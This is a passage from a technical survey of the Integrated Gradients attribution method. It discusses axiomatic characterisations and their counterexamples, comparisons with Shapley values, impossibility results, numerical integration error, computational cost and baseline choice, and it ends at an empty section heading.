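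For example, their rule gives the path x₁ = t² and x₂ = t + t² from (0, 0) to (1, 2). For F = x₁x₂, IG attributes 1 to each feature, while the curved path attributes about 1.17 to x₁ and 0.83 to x₂. Both methods preserve symmetry, so IG is not the only path method that does.

Contrary to Lerma and Lucas's claim, their paths are not always monotone. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), their formula first takes x₁ below zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give another rule that avoids this problem, so the counterexample still holds. They also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, under which swapping the values of two symmetric features must swap their attributions. This axiom doesn't single out IG either, because a method can take a detour for one input as long as it takes the mirror-image detour for the mirror-image input.

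Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line. Other researchers use curved paths for practical reasons, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) and *IG2* (2024) both argue that their paths preserve symmetry.

The 2017 paper's conditions for completeness are also too weak. They require only that the function be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that Cantor's staircase meets both conditions but breaks completeness. It rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under stricter conditions that suit common networks. The function must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness has an upper limit, and differentiable at almost every point of the path.

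### Where Friedman's theorem does not apply

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies a separate problem with the first step. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs start at zero, vary smoothly and never fall when a demand rises, and that nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature increases, and attributions can be negative.

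Their counterexample again uses F = x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path takes a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

| Stretch of the path | Change in output | Feature that moves |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 | x₂ |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | +1 | x₁ |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | −1 | x₂ |

The attributions are 1 and −1. They add up to zero, as they should, because the output is 0 at both ends, and the method satisfies all four axioms in the first step. But F never falls when a feature rises, so neither a monotone path nor an average of monotone paths could give a negative attribution here. The 2017 claim is therefore false if "path methods" has the same meaning as in Friedman's theorem.

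Allowing non-monotone paths can also violate Sensitivity (a). On the same detour, let F = x₁(1 − x₂). The output rises from 0 to 1, and x₁ is the only feature that differs between baseline and input. But x₁ changes only while x₂ is 1 and F stays at 0, so x₁ gets zero attribution and x₂ gets the whole change. Completeness still holds, but Sensitivity (a) fails. Lundstrom and colleagues note that completeness implies Sensitivity (a) for monotone paths, but not for attribution methods in general.

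They repair the first step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If moving any feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output, then no attribution may be negative. The detour breaks this rule when F = x₁x₂. For smooth functions, only monotone path methods and their averages satisfy the new axiom together with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity (b).

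The proof applies Friedman's theorem to networks by adding a linear function. A smooth function has limited slopes over a bounded range of inputs, so adding a steep enough linear function produces a sum that never decreases. Friedman's theorem applies to this sum, and linearity then lets us subtract the linear function's attributions. The result extends to ReLU networks when almost none of the path lies on a kink. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in two other uniqueness claims, both from 2020, and closed it with the same axiom. They left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average over paths, monotone or not.

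### Repaired characterisations

Neither repair makes IG unique by itself, since many monotone paths remain. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn showed in 2023 that stronger axioms can do so.

One way to close the gap that Lerma and Lucas found is to consider only single monotone paths and add affine scale invariance to the symmetry axiom. If an engineer adapts a model to take temperatures in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit, for example, the same temperatures should get the same attributions. For a path method, this means the path must stretch and shift with the features. Stretching and shifting can turn a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones into any other pair, and the symmetry proof shows that the path between those two points is straight. The path must therefore be straight between every baseline and input.

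Another argument for uniqueness considers all attribution methods, not just path methods. It requires a method to satisfy linearity, affine scale invariance, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality means that when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each attribution must be proportional to the feature's value. For instance, investors in a common fund should each receive a return in proportion to their investment. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom looks more natural for cost sharing than for machine learning.

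Symmetric monotonicity is perhaps the most informative of the new axioms. It compares the attribution per unit of change, Aᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), across features and functions. Suppose the slope of F with respect to feature i is at most the slope of G with respect to feature j throughout the box between baseline and input. Then feature i's attribution per unit in F must not exceed feature j's in G. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input must get zero attribution. The economist H. Peyton Young used symmetric monotonicity in 1985 to characterise Aumann and Shapley's rule.

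Only IG satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity (b). To see why, let F = x₁x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, and let G = x₂²/2.

1. G depends only on x₂, so Sensitivity (b) and completeness give x₂ the whole rise in G, which is 1/2.
2. The slope of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope of G with respect to x₂ is also x₂.
3. Since the slopes are equal everywhere, symmetric monotonicity applies in both directions, and the attributions per unit must be equal. So x₁ gets 1/2 in F.

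The full proof repeats the same argument to prove the result for every product of powers of the features. Linearity extends the result to polynomials, which can approximate the slopes of any smooth function.

The fourth route begins with those products. In F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, x₁ appears as a factor a hundred times and x₂ once. With a baseline of zero, IG attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. A method must be IG if it divides every such product in proportion to its exponents and its attributions for successive polynomial approximations of a function converge to its attributions for the function itself.

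The last result covers only functions that polynomials of this kind can approximate, which excludes networks with ReLUs. The other three extend to such networks wherever IG exists. They also cover networks that take maximums, because max(x₁, x₂) equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Derivatives do not exist at the kinks, so for symmetric monotonicity Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or compare slopes over very small finite steps.

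They also prove that we can approximate a ReLU network's IG attributions by replacing every ReLU(z) with a rounded version, the softplus function ln(1 + e^(αz))/α. As α grows, the softplus becomes sharper and the attributions approach those of the original network, provided that almost none of the line lies on kinks. This condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where IG is undefined for the same reason as for min(x₁, x₂). The softplus version still gives each feature a reasonable attribution of 1/2 at every value of α.

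*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a given smooth path, a set of axioms permits only the path integral above as the attribution rule, but the user must still choose the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* objects that every characterisation of IG fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so none of them frees IG from assumptions. This objection is too strong for the theorem on symmetric monotonicity, which does not mention paths. But that theorem assumes a single baseline, and a reader who rejects symmetric monotonicity has no reason to accept the theorem's conclusion.

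Some papers still claim uniqueness from weaker axioms. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) claims it from seven axioms that include symmetry and non-decreasing positivity. However, adding non-decreasing positivity to the six axioms in the table above does not guarantee uniqueness, because Shapley values satisfy all seven.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value is the main alternative to IG among attribution methods justified by axioms, and SHAP is a popular family of tools for estimating it. The method switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values and credits each with the resulting change in output. It averages each feature's credit over every possible order. Each order is a path along the edges of a box with the baseline and the input at opposite corners, so the Shapley value is an average of monotone path methods.

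Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on F = min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along IG's straight line, x₁ is always the smaller feature and determines the output, so IG attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can switch from their baseline values to their input values. If x₁ switches first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ switches, so x₂ is attributed the full increase. If x₂ switches first, x₁ is attributed the full increase. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2.

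Both answers make sense. IG credits the feature that limited the output, while the Shapley value credits both because the output would be 0 without either of them. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective", and neither preference follows from the six axioms.

The same function shows a weakness of IG. At (1, 1.01), IG still attributes everything to x₁, but at (1, 0.99), x₂ is the smaller feature and gets the entire 0.99. The attribution switches from one feature to the other even though the output changes by only 0.01. The Shapley value stays close to 1/2 for each feature. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that IG can be hypersensitive to the input in networks with ReLUs or maxima, but that its attributions change gradually if the function's gradient does.

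The methods also differ on products. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the Shapley value gives each feature half, since the product is zero until both features have switched from 0 to their input values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this naive given the structure of the function. Symmetric monotonicity rules out this kind of equal split. For example, take F = x₁x₂², with both features going from 0 to 1. The slope of F with respect to x₁ is x₂², which is also the slope of G = x₂³/3 with respect to x₂. Since G depends only on x₂, that feature must get the full change in G, which is 1/3. Symmetric monotonicity then requires x₁ to get 1/3 in F, as it does under IG. The Shapley value assigns it 1/2.

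The method also requires a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, with one feature per pixel, has 10,000! possible orders, and following just one of them takes 10,000 runs of the network. Sampling orders reduces the computation, but the method still feeds the network images that mix actual and baseline pixel values. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar inputs produce misleading attributions.

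### What the axioms do not guarantee

A strange attribution can come from the data, the network or the attribution method, and Sundararajan and colleagues intend the axioms to rule out only the method as the cause. The axioms also leave interactions between features unexplained. In the product example, each feature gets an attribution of 1/2, the same as for the sum x₁/2 + x₂/2, although neither feature has any effect in the product without the other.

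Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more serious limit. A user who sees a feature's attribution from IG, SHAP or any other complete and linear method cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when predicting how the output would respond to a small change in that feature. "Linear" here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Methods that satisfy both Linearity and Sensitivity (b) have this property.

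One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two functions:

- The first is F(x) = x, which rises steadily.
- The second rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, and then falls with a slope of −1.

Both outputs equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness x has an attribution of 1 in both, but increasing x slightly raises the first output and lowers the second. The general proof extends this to any pair of local behaviours and any attribution. It keeps the desired behaviour near the input and adjusts the function further away until the attribution has the required value.

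The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of models is rich enough to contain these adjusted functions. Reasonably sized ReLU networks meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and IG describes their response to changes exactly. The plain gradient also succeeds for any network if the change is small enough, which reverses the two methods' ranking under Sensitivity (a). The gradient describes what happens near the input, while IG accounts for the difference from the baseline, so each can fail when used for the other's purpose.

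Bilodeau and colleagues measure performance on the worst function in the class, and they concede that, as far as their theory shows, training might rarely produce such functions. They also have an average-case result for the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also found that IG and SHAP came close to random guessing in most experiments on trained networks.

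Their alternative is to query the model directly. They calculate that roughly 20,000 random trials would be enough to check whether changing any of ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The trials would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how steep the function can be, because without one, any number of trials could miss a narrow spike.

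Some responses extend the negative result, and others try to avoid it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, but that attributions to groups of features can. It contrasts this result with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which it describes as a result about complex functions. This overstates the difference, because their theorem requires a rich class of models, but the counterexamples within that class can be as simple as the two functions above.

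*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes faithful explanations from informative ones. An informative explanation must narrow down how the function behaves beyond what the prediction already reveals. The gradient can also fail this test. If a function consists of flat steps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which is correct but doesn't help locate the steps.

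Bilodeau and colleagues cite two other theorems, which concern stability. In 2019, Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret proved that a complete attribution for a piecewise-linear model cannot depend only on the weights of the piece that contains the input. In 2022, Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven showed that attributions which vary continuously with the input can fail to indicate which way to change a feature when the input is close to a decision boundary.

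If two features carry nearly the same information, a model may rely mainly on the first after one training run and mainly on the second after another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a ranking that reflects each model must then change between runs, and that a ranking that stays the same must either misrepresent one of the models or leave the two features unranked. They checked the proof by computer. Implementation Invariance does not prevent this problem, because it applies only to networks that compute exactly the same function, and retrained networks seldom do.

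Caraker and colleagues also summarise Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong, since IG has both. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from methods that have both properties.

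## Computing the integral with a finite number of gradients

Software can't evaluate the gradient at every point between the baseline and the input, so it uses an average over m points instead. Sundararajan and colleagues space the points evenly and end at the input:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

In practice, the calculation has seven steps:

1. Choose the output F to explain, such as the probability of one class. For a language model, F must be the score or probability of a token, because the token's number in the vocabulary has no gradient.
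2. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of points m.
3. Compute the m points along the line from x′ to x.
4. Run the network on all the points as a batch, and compute the gradient of F at each one.
5. Average the gradients separately for each feature.
6. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
7. Add up the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′), which exact attributions would equal. If the gap is too large, increase m and repeat.

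The comparison in step 7 is the completeness check. It needs only the outputs at the baseline and the input, so it adds almost no computation.

### The error from a single kink

For the one-ReLU function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the correct attribution is 1. With m = 5, the formula evaluates the gradient at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the attribution is 0.8. With m = 51, 25 of the points lie below the kink at x = 1, and the attribution is 0.98.

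The midpoint rule divides the line into m equal parts and takes the gradient at the midpoint of each. With m = 4, the points are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. Half of them lie below the kink, so the attribution is exactly 1.

This is partly luck, because the kink happens to be halfway along the line. If the input is 3 instead of 2, the midpoint rule with m = 4 gives an attribution of 0.75. If the input is 2 but m = 5, the middle point lands on the kink, where deep-learning libraries normally set the derivative of a ReLU to 0, so the attribution is 0.8.

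### Comparing integration rules

Two other rules are common. The trapezoid rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each part of the line. Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses m unevenly spaced points with unequal weights, chosen to give the exact integral if the gradient along the line is a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or less, which is degree nine or less for five points.

The table compares the rules, using five gradients for each, on the one-ReLU example with an input of 3 and on the smooth saturating function 1 − e^(−5x) with an input of 1. Both baselines are 0.

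| Rule | One ReLU (correct: 1) | Smooth function (correct: 0.993) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum starting at the baseline | 1.200 | 1.571 |
| Sum ending at the input | 0.600 | 0.578 |
| Midpoint | 1.200 | 0.953 |
| Trapezoid | 1.125 | 1.119 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 1.073 | 0.993 |

Gauss–Legendre is accurate to about two millionths on the smooth function, but it is 7% off on the ReLU. No polynomial closely follows a gradient that jumps from 1 to 0, so the rule loses most of its advantage.

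Steep stretches also cause errors when the slope changes quickly. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Singhi and Swain (2024) derive an approximate bound on the error of a sum that starts at the baseline. Each interval contributes half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the interval's width. With m equal intervals, the bound is proportional to 1/m and to the total amount by which the gradient rises and falls along the line, so a steep stretch with a constant slope adds nothing to it.

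A very narrow steep stretch can produce large errors. Suppose the output rises by 1 within a thousandth of the line and is flat everywhere else. With 100 evenly spaced points, probably none falls in the steep stretch, and the total attribution is 0 instead of 1. If one does, the sum applies the slope there to a hundredth of the line, ten times the width of the steep stretch, and the total is 10.

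In networks built from ReLUs, the gradient is constant between kinks, so one gradient per piece gives the exact integral. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every kink on the line, and uses it to measure the error of the usual sums on three classifiers of small photographs. The table gives the average number of gradients needed for the exact answer and for an error of at most 5%, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points.

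| Network | Exact | Sum from baseline | Sum to input | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The trapezoid rule needed the fewest points on average, and Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend it. But for every network, it was less accurate than the simpler sums on some images. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* also compared approximations with exact attributions, using a smooth statistical model of wine quality. The trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas to the gradient, were clearly better than the sum ending at the input.

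Uneven spacing can put more points where the gradient changes. Singhi and Swain choose the points that minimise their upper bound on the error, and report that this reduces the computation needed for attributions by up to a factor of four. In *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), adaptive spacing improved a variant of IG that concentrates on the part of the path where the model makes its decision, but had only a minor effect on ordinary IG.

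### How many points are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because the network was highly nonlinear.

Makino, Asazuma and colleagues tested this advice on transformers in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (2024), a student workshop paper at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They used the base and large versions of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to classify text from two collections of news articles, AG News and 20 News, and from SST-2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative. For each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, they drew 100 test inputs and recorded the first number of points at which the total came within 5%.

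The number of points needed varied greatly between inputs, even for the same model and dataset. For BERT-large on AG News, about 60 of the 100 inputs needed no more than 100 points, and 98 needed no more than 1,000. For each combination of model and dataset, 1,000 points were enough for between 95 and 100 inputs. But for BERT-large on AG News, some totals were still off by more than 700% at 5,000 points.

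Using more points didn't always reduce the error. On one input, the error was largest at 270 points and smallest at 870, because the gradient was near zero along most of the line and had a large spike that the 270 points missed. Makino and colleagues therefore recommend choosing m separately for each input, for example by doubling it until the error stabilizes.

These counts are somewhat optimistic, since an error that rises and falls can dip below 5% by chance. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw cases where 5 points gave an accurate answer but 4 or 6 gave a poor one. To exclude such chance results, they required the error to stay within 5% for up to five more points.

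Makino and colleagues also found that ordinary sums consistently did better than Gauss–Legendre. This would make sense if the gradients had sharp spikes, but the paper's formula for Gauss–Legendre is wrong. It uses the weights to move the points instead of multiplying the gradients by them. If the code has the same mistake, the comparison is invalid.

Larger models may need more points. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 points. The completeness error levelled off at around 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, while the paper used 1,000 for Qwen. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) measured the error in a vision transformer. Averaged over pictures of pill bottles, it was 1.8% at 128 points, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2%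 at 512. For convertibles, it was still 1.1% at 512.

### What the completeness check can miss

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the completeness check equals the numerical error in the integral of the sum of the features' contributions. A large gap therefore shows that some attributions are wrong. Errors in different attributions can cancel, though, so attributions can be wrong even when the gap is small.

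For example, let F = f(x₁) − f(x₂), where f is the one-ReLU function and both features go from 0 to 2. The correct attributions are 1 and −1. With m = 5, the 2017 formula gives 0.8 and −0.8. Both are off by 20%, yet they add up to 0, exactly the change in output.

Sotoudeh and Thakur found the same problem in trained networks. For each image, they chose a number of points that made the total approximately correct, as the 2017 paper advises, then compared the attributions with the exact ones. The average error was 25% for the small network, 24% for the medium one and 45% for the large one.

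A better test is to recompute the attributions with more points and see whether the individual values change. Liu and colleagues did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits, dividing its output among routes through its neurons. The total was already within 1% at 8 points, but they used 64. For most images, more than 90% of the top-ranked routes at 64 points were also top-ranked at 512.

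Attribution values can be inaccurate even when their ranking is stable. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) attributed a language model's uncertainty about an answer, measured from 0 to 1, to the tokens in the question. They used expected gradients, a variant of IG that evaluates the gradient at random points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. On four artificial questions with a baseline of zero, changing the number of samples barely changed the ranking of tokens, with a median correlation of 0.98. But the attributions changed by 34%, and their sum differed from the correct value by 0.64.

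Errors can also cancel between baselines. When averaging IG over several of them, Achara and colleagues therefore check completeness separately for each baseline.

### Time and memory

IG needs m forward and backward passes for each input, while gradient times input needs one, according to the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* of Captum, Meta's open-source attribution library. All the points on the line are known in advance, so software can process many of them in parallel. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) timed IG on an image classifier and found that the total time still grows in proportion to m. Guided IG has to process the points one at a time because it uses each gradient to choose the next point.

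*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on film reviews. IG took 6.45 seconds per review on Llama-3.1 8B and 9.05 on Mistral 7B, while gradient times input took 0.63 and 0.80. At 0.63 seconds per gradient, computing IG with 500 points, one at a time, would take more than five minutes.

Long answers take more computation because each generated token has its own probability to explain, which requires a separate run of IG. If one attribution for the whole answer is enough, F can be the sum of the tokens' scores, which requires only one run.

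Large studies can use a lot of computing time. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, used about 1,148 hours on H100 GPUs for IG. Averaging over many baselines also requires many gradients. For a single question, Achara and colleagues used 128 baselines, with 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, or 73,216 gradients in all.

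Memory limits how many points the software can process at once, because the backward pass needs the activations from every layer for every point. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, storing just one vector per token in each layer takes about 0.26 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Fifty points need 13 gigabytes, and a backward pass usually stores several vectors per token in each layer. Achara and colleagues processed eight points at a time on a model with 3 billion parameters and two on a model with 7 billion, mostly using GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory.

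Low-precision number formats can also cause numerical errors. One attribution for Llama-2 7B produced infinite or undefined values in FP16, a common 16-bit format. Switching to BF16, which has the same size but a wider range, fixed this.

### Software defaults

By default, Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 50 points and a baseline of all zeros. It also offers the midpoint rule, the trapezoid rule, and left and right Riemann sums. It processes all the points in one batch, which can exhaust GPU memory. Captum's *FAQ* recommends splitting the points into the largest batches that fit rather than using fewer points, which can make the approximation worse.

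*IntegratedGradients* in Seldon's Alibi library also defaults to Gauss–Legendre with 50 points, but limits the batch size to 100. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* uses the trapezoid rule, with 50 points in its example.

These defaults fall within the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended in 2017, but they are a tenth of the number at which the error levelled off for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Captum reports the completeness gap only if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`. The gap is in the units of the output, so the user must divide it by F(x) − F(x′) to compare it with the 5% guideline. If F(x) and F(x′) are nearly equal, the percentage can be large even when the gap is small, so the raw gap is more informative.

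## Choosing the baseline

For F = σ(4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) at the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gave x₁ an attribution of 0.603 and x₂ an attribution of 0.302. If we move the baseline to (0, 1), only x₁ differs between the baseline and the input, so x₁ gets the whole difference in output, 0.684, and x₂ gets nothing.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
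| (0, 0) | 0.047 | 0.603 | 0.302 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | 0.684 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0 | 0.222 |

Suppose F is a patient's risk of a disease, and each feature is 1 if the patient has a certain symptom and 0 otherwise. Our patient has both symptoms and a risk of 0.953. The baseline (0, 0) compares this patient with someone who has neither symptom. The baseline (0, 1) compares the patient with someone who has only the second symptom, so the second symptom can't explain why their risks differ. All three rows are correct, but each answers a different question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes the question clear.

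### The criteria from 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero. By completeness, the attributions then add up to roughly the input's score, so the user can treat each one as a share of that score and ignore the baseline.

A low score alone does not make a point a good baseline. In the logistic example, the point (−1, 2) has the same output as (0, 0), because 4 × (−1) + 2 × 2 − 3 is also −3. But with (−1, 2) as the baseline, the attributions are 1.207 for x₁ and −0.302 for x₂.

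Sundararajan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with images. Someone could change the pixels in a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. The altered picture would pass the first test as a baseline for a photograph of an elephant, but the attributions could then include artefacts from it. The researchers therefore add a second criterion, that the baseline should contain no signal, so that any pattern in the attributions comes from the input. They think a black image and random noise both meet this criterion, though black may show edges more cleanly. For text they recommend an all-zero embedding.

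Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the first criterion. They study DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and outputs the coordinates of a box around each one. Given a black image, DETR still outputs boxes with nonzero coordinates. Cui and Fan argue that near-zero scores are easy to obtain in classifiers only because softmax pushes most probabilities towards zero. They allow any input as the baseline, provided the user reads the attributions as explaining the difference between the baseline's output and the original input's output.

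IG does not require the baseline's output to be near zero, since completeness holds for every baseline. A near-zero output is useful when zero means "no evidence", as it does for a class probability, but a coordinate of zero is no more neutral than one with any other value.

The second criterion is hard to meet even in classifiers. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested images made entirely of common baselines and found that the model confidently predicted a class for most of them. A baseline can therefore have a near-zero probability for "elephant" and a high probability for another class. Between such a baseline and the photograph, the probability of "elephant" rises partly because the evidence for the other class disappears, and the attributions include this effect.

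### The blind spot

A feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution, so a black baseline gives black pixels none, even when they make up the object. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) illustrate this in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts received no attribution. With a white baseline, the white patches would receive none instead.

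In tabular data, the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, yet a baseline of all zeros would give that reading zero attribution. This baseline can also mislead for low readings above zero. In an invented model, the risk is 1 at a blood sugar of 0, 0.6 at 40 and 0 at a healthy level of 90. For a patient at 40, the zero baseline gives blood sugar an attribution of −0.4, as if the low reading had protected the patient. A baseline of 90 gives it an attribution of 0.6.

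Disease can also appear in an image as something missing. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. A zero baseline nearly matches the diseased part of the recording, so IG gives that part little attribution, although a doctor would look there.

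With an average baseline, IG can miss the importance of features whose values are close to average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tested IG on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection, with the system's mean state as the baseline. IG assigned little importance to all three variables near the centre of the system's range, where their values are close to the mean.

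A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline should still get an attribution of zero, because it can't account for any difference between the two outputs. To find out whether black pixels mattered, the user has to choose a baseline in which those pixels are not black.

### What other baselines assume

| Baseline | What stands for missing information | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | One fixed colour | Pixels of that colour get zero |
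| Farthest image | The opposite extreme of each colour value | The baseline still shows the object's outline |
| Blurred copy | The image without its fine detail | Smooth areas get little attribution |
| Uniform noise | A random colour for each pixel | Some pixels match the input by chance |
| Gaussian noise | The input with random changes | The baseline may still show the object |
| Training average | The typical value of each feature | No real input may look like the average |
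| Training example | Another real input | The example contains signals of its own |

A user who chooses a constant-colour baseline needs to check which colour the network receives. Many image networks subtract the training set's average colour from each picture before processing it. After this step, an array of zeros represents a mid-tone image rather than a black one, so a library's default all-zeros baseline may not be black.

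In the farthest image, each colour value is the minimum or maximum of its range, whichever is farther from the value in the original. Every value then changes by at least half the range, which removes the blind spot. But the result looks like a photographic negative and contains a lot of information about the original. Sturmfels and colleagues object that IG no longer compares the image with a lack of information.

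A blurred copy of the image is closer to the everyday idea of missing detail. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so a pixel in a clear sky hardly changes and gets little attribution, while a pixel on an edge changes a lot. If the sky was important to the prediction, attributions computed with this baseline tend not to show it.

If baselines are drawn from Gaussian noise centred on the input, each feature's attribution in a linear model averages to zero over many baselines. The attribution to feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the noise is as likely to raise a feature as to lower it, so the positive and negative values cancel however large the weight. The average can still reflect how a network curves around the input, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributes to a linear score.

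Using an average of the training data as the baseline avoids extreme values, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that the mean state of a system with many variables may never occur. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which analyses microscope slides for tumours, points out that the average favours whichever class is more common, and that a randomly chosen example may belong to the same class as the input. The paper instead compares patches from tumour slides with patches from tumour-free slides. This choice suits the question of what distinguishes a tumour slide from a healthy one, but the user must know the two classes in advance.

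### Expected Gradients

Instead of relying on one baseline, we can average the attributions over many. Gabriel Erion and colleagues proposed doing this with baselines drawn from a distribution D, and called the method Expected Gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

The symbol E stands for the average over random baselines x′ from D and random values of α between 0 and 1. Usually D is the training data. The software draws k pairs of a baseline and an α, computes one gradient for each pair, and averages the k products:

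EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) × ∂F(x′⁽ʲ⁾ + α⁽ʲ⁾(x − x′⁽ʲ⁾))/∂xᵢ

With k = 500, Expected Gradients computes as many gradients as IG with 500 points, but each usually comes from a different line. Sturmfels and colleagues found that it converges more slowly than IG for the same number of samples. Its exact attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over D.

In the symptom example, suppose the four possible patients, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), are equally common. Expected Gradients averages the three rows of the first table and a fourth row, which is all zeros because the baseline (1, 1) equals the input. The result is 0.322 for x₁ and 0.131 for x₂. These add up to 0.453, which is the patient's risk of 0.953 minus the average risk of 0.5.

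Averaging the baselines before applying IG gives different attributions. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5), IG attributes 0.302 to x₁ and 0.151 to x₂. This compares the patient with a nonexistent person who has half of each symptom, whereas Expected Gradients uses only real patients as baselines. In both methods, the points between the baseline and the input can still be unrealistic.

Averaging over baselines reduces the effect of the blind spot but doesn't remove it. Half of the four patients have the first symptom, so half of the baselines give x₁ an attribution of zero. The average also doesn't show how much the individual attributions vary. For x₁, they range from 0 to 0.684.

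The user still has to choose D, and a general sample of the training data is not always the best choice. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero. Background events are the ordinary collisions that a detector must distinguish from the interesting ones.

### What comparisons have found

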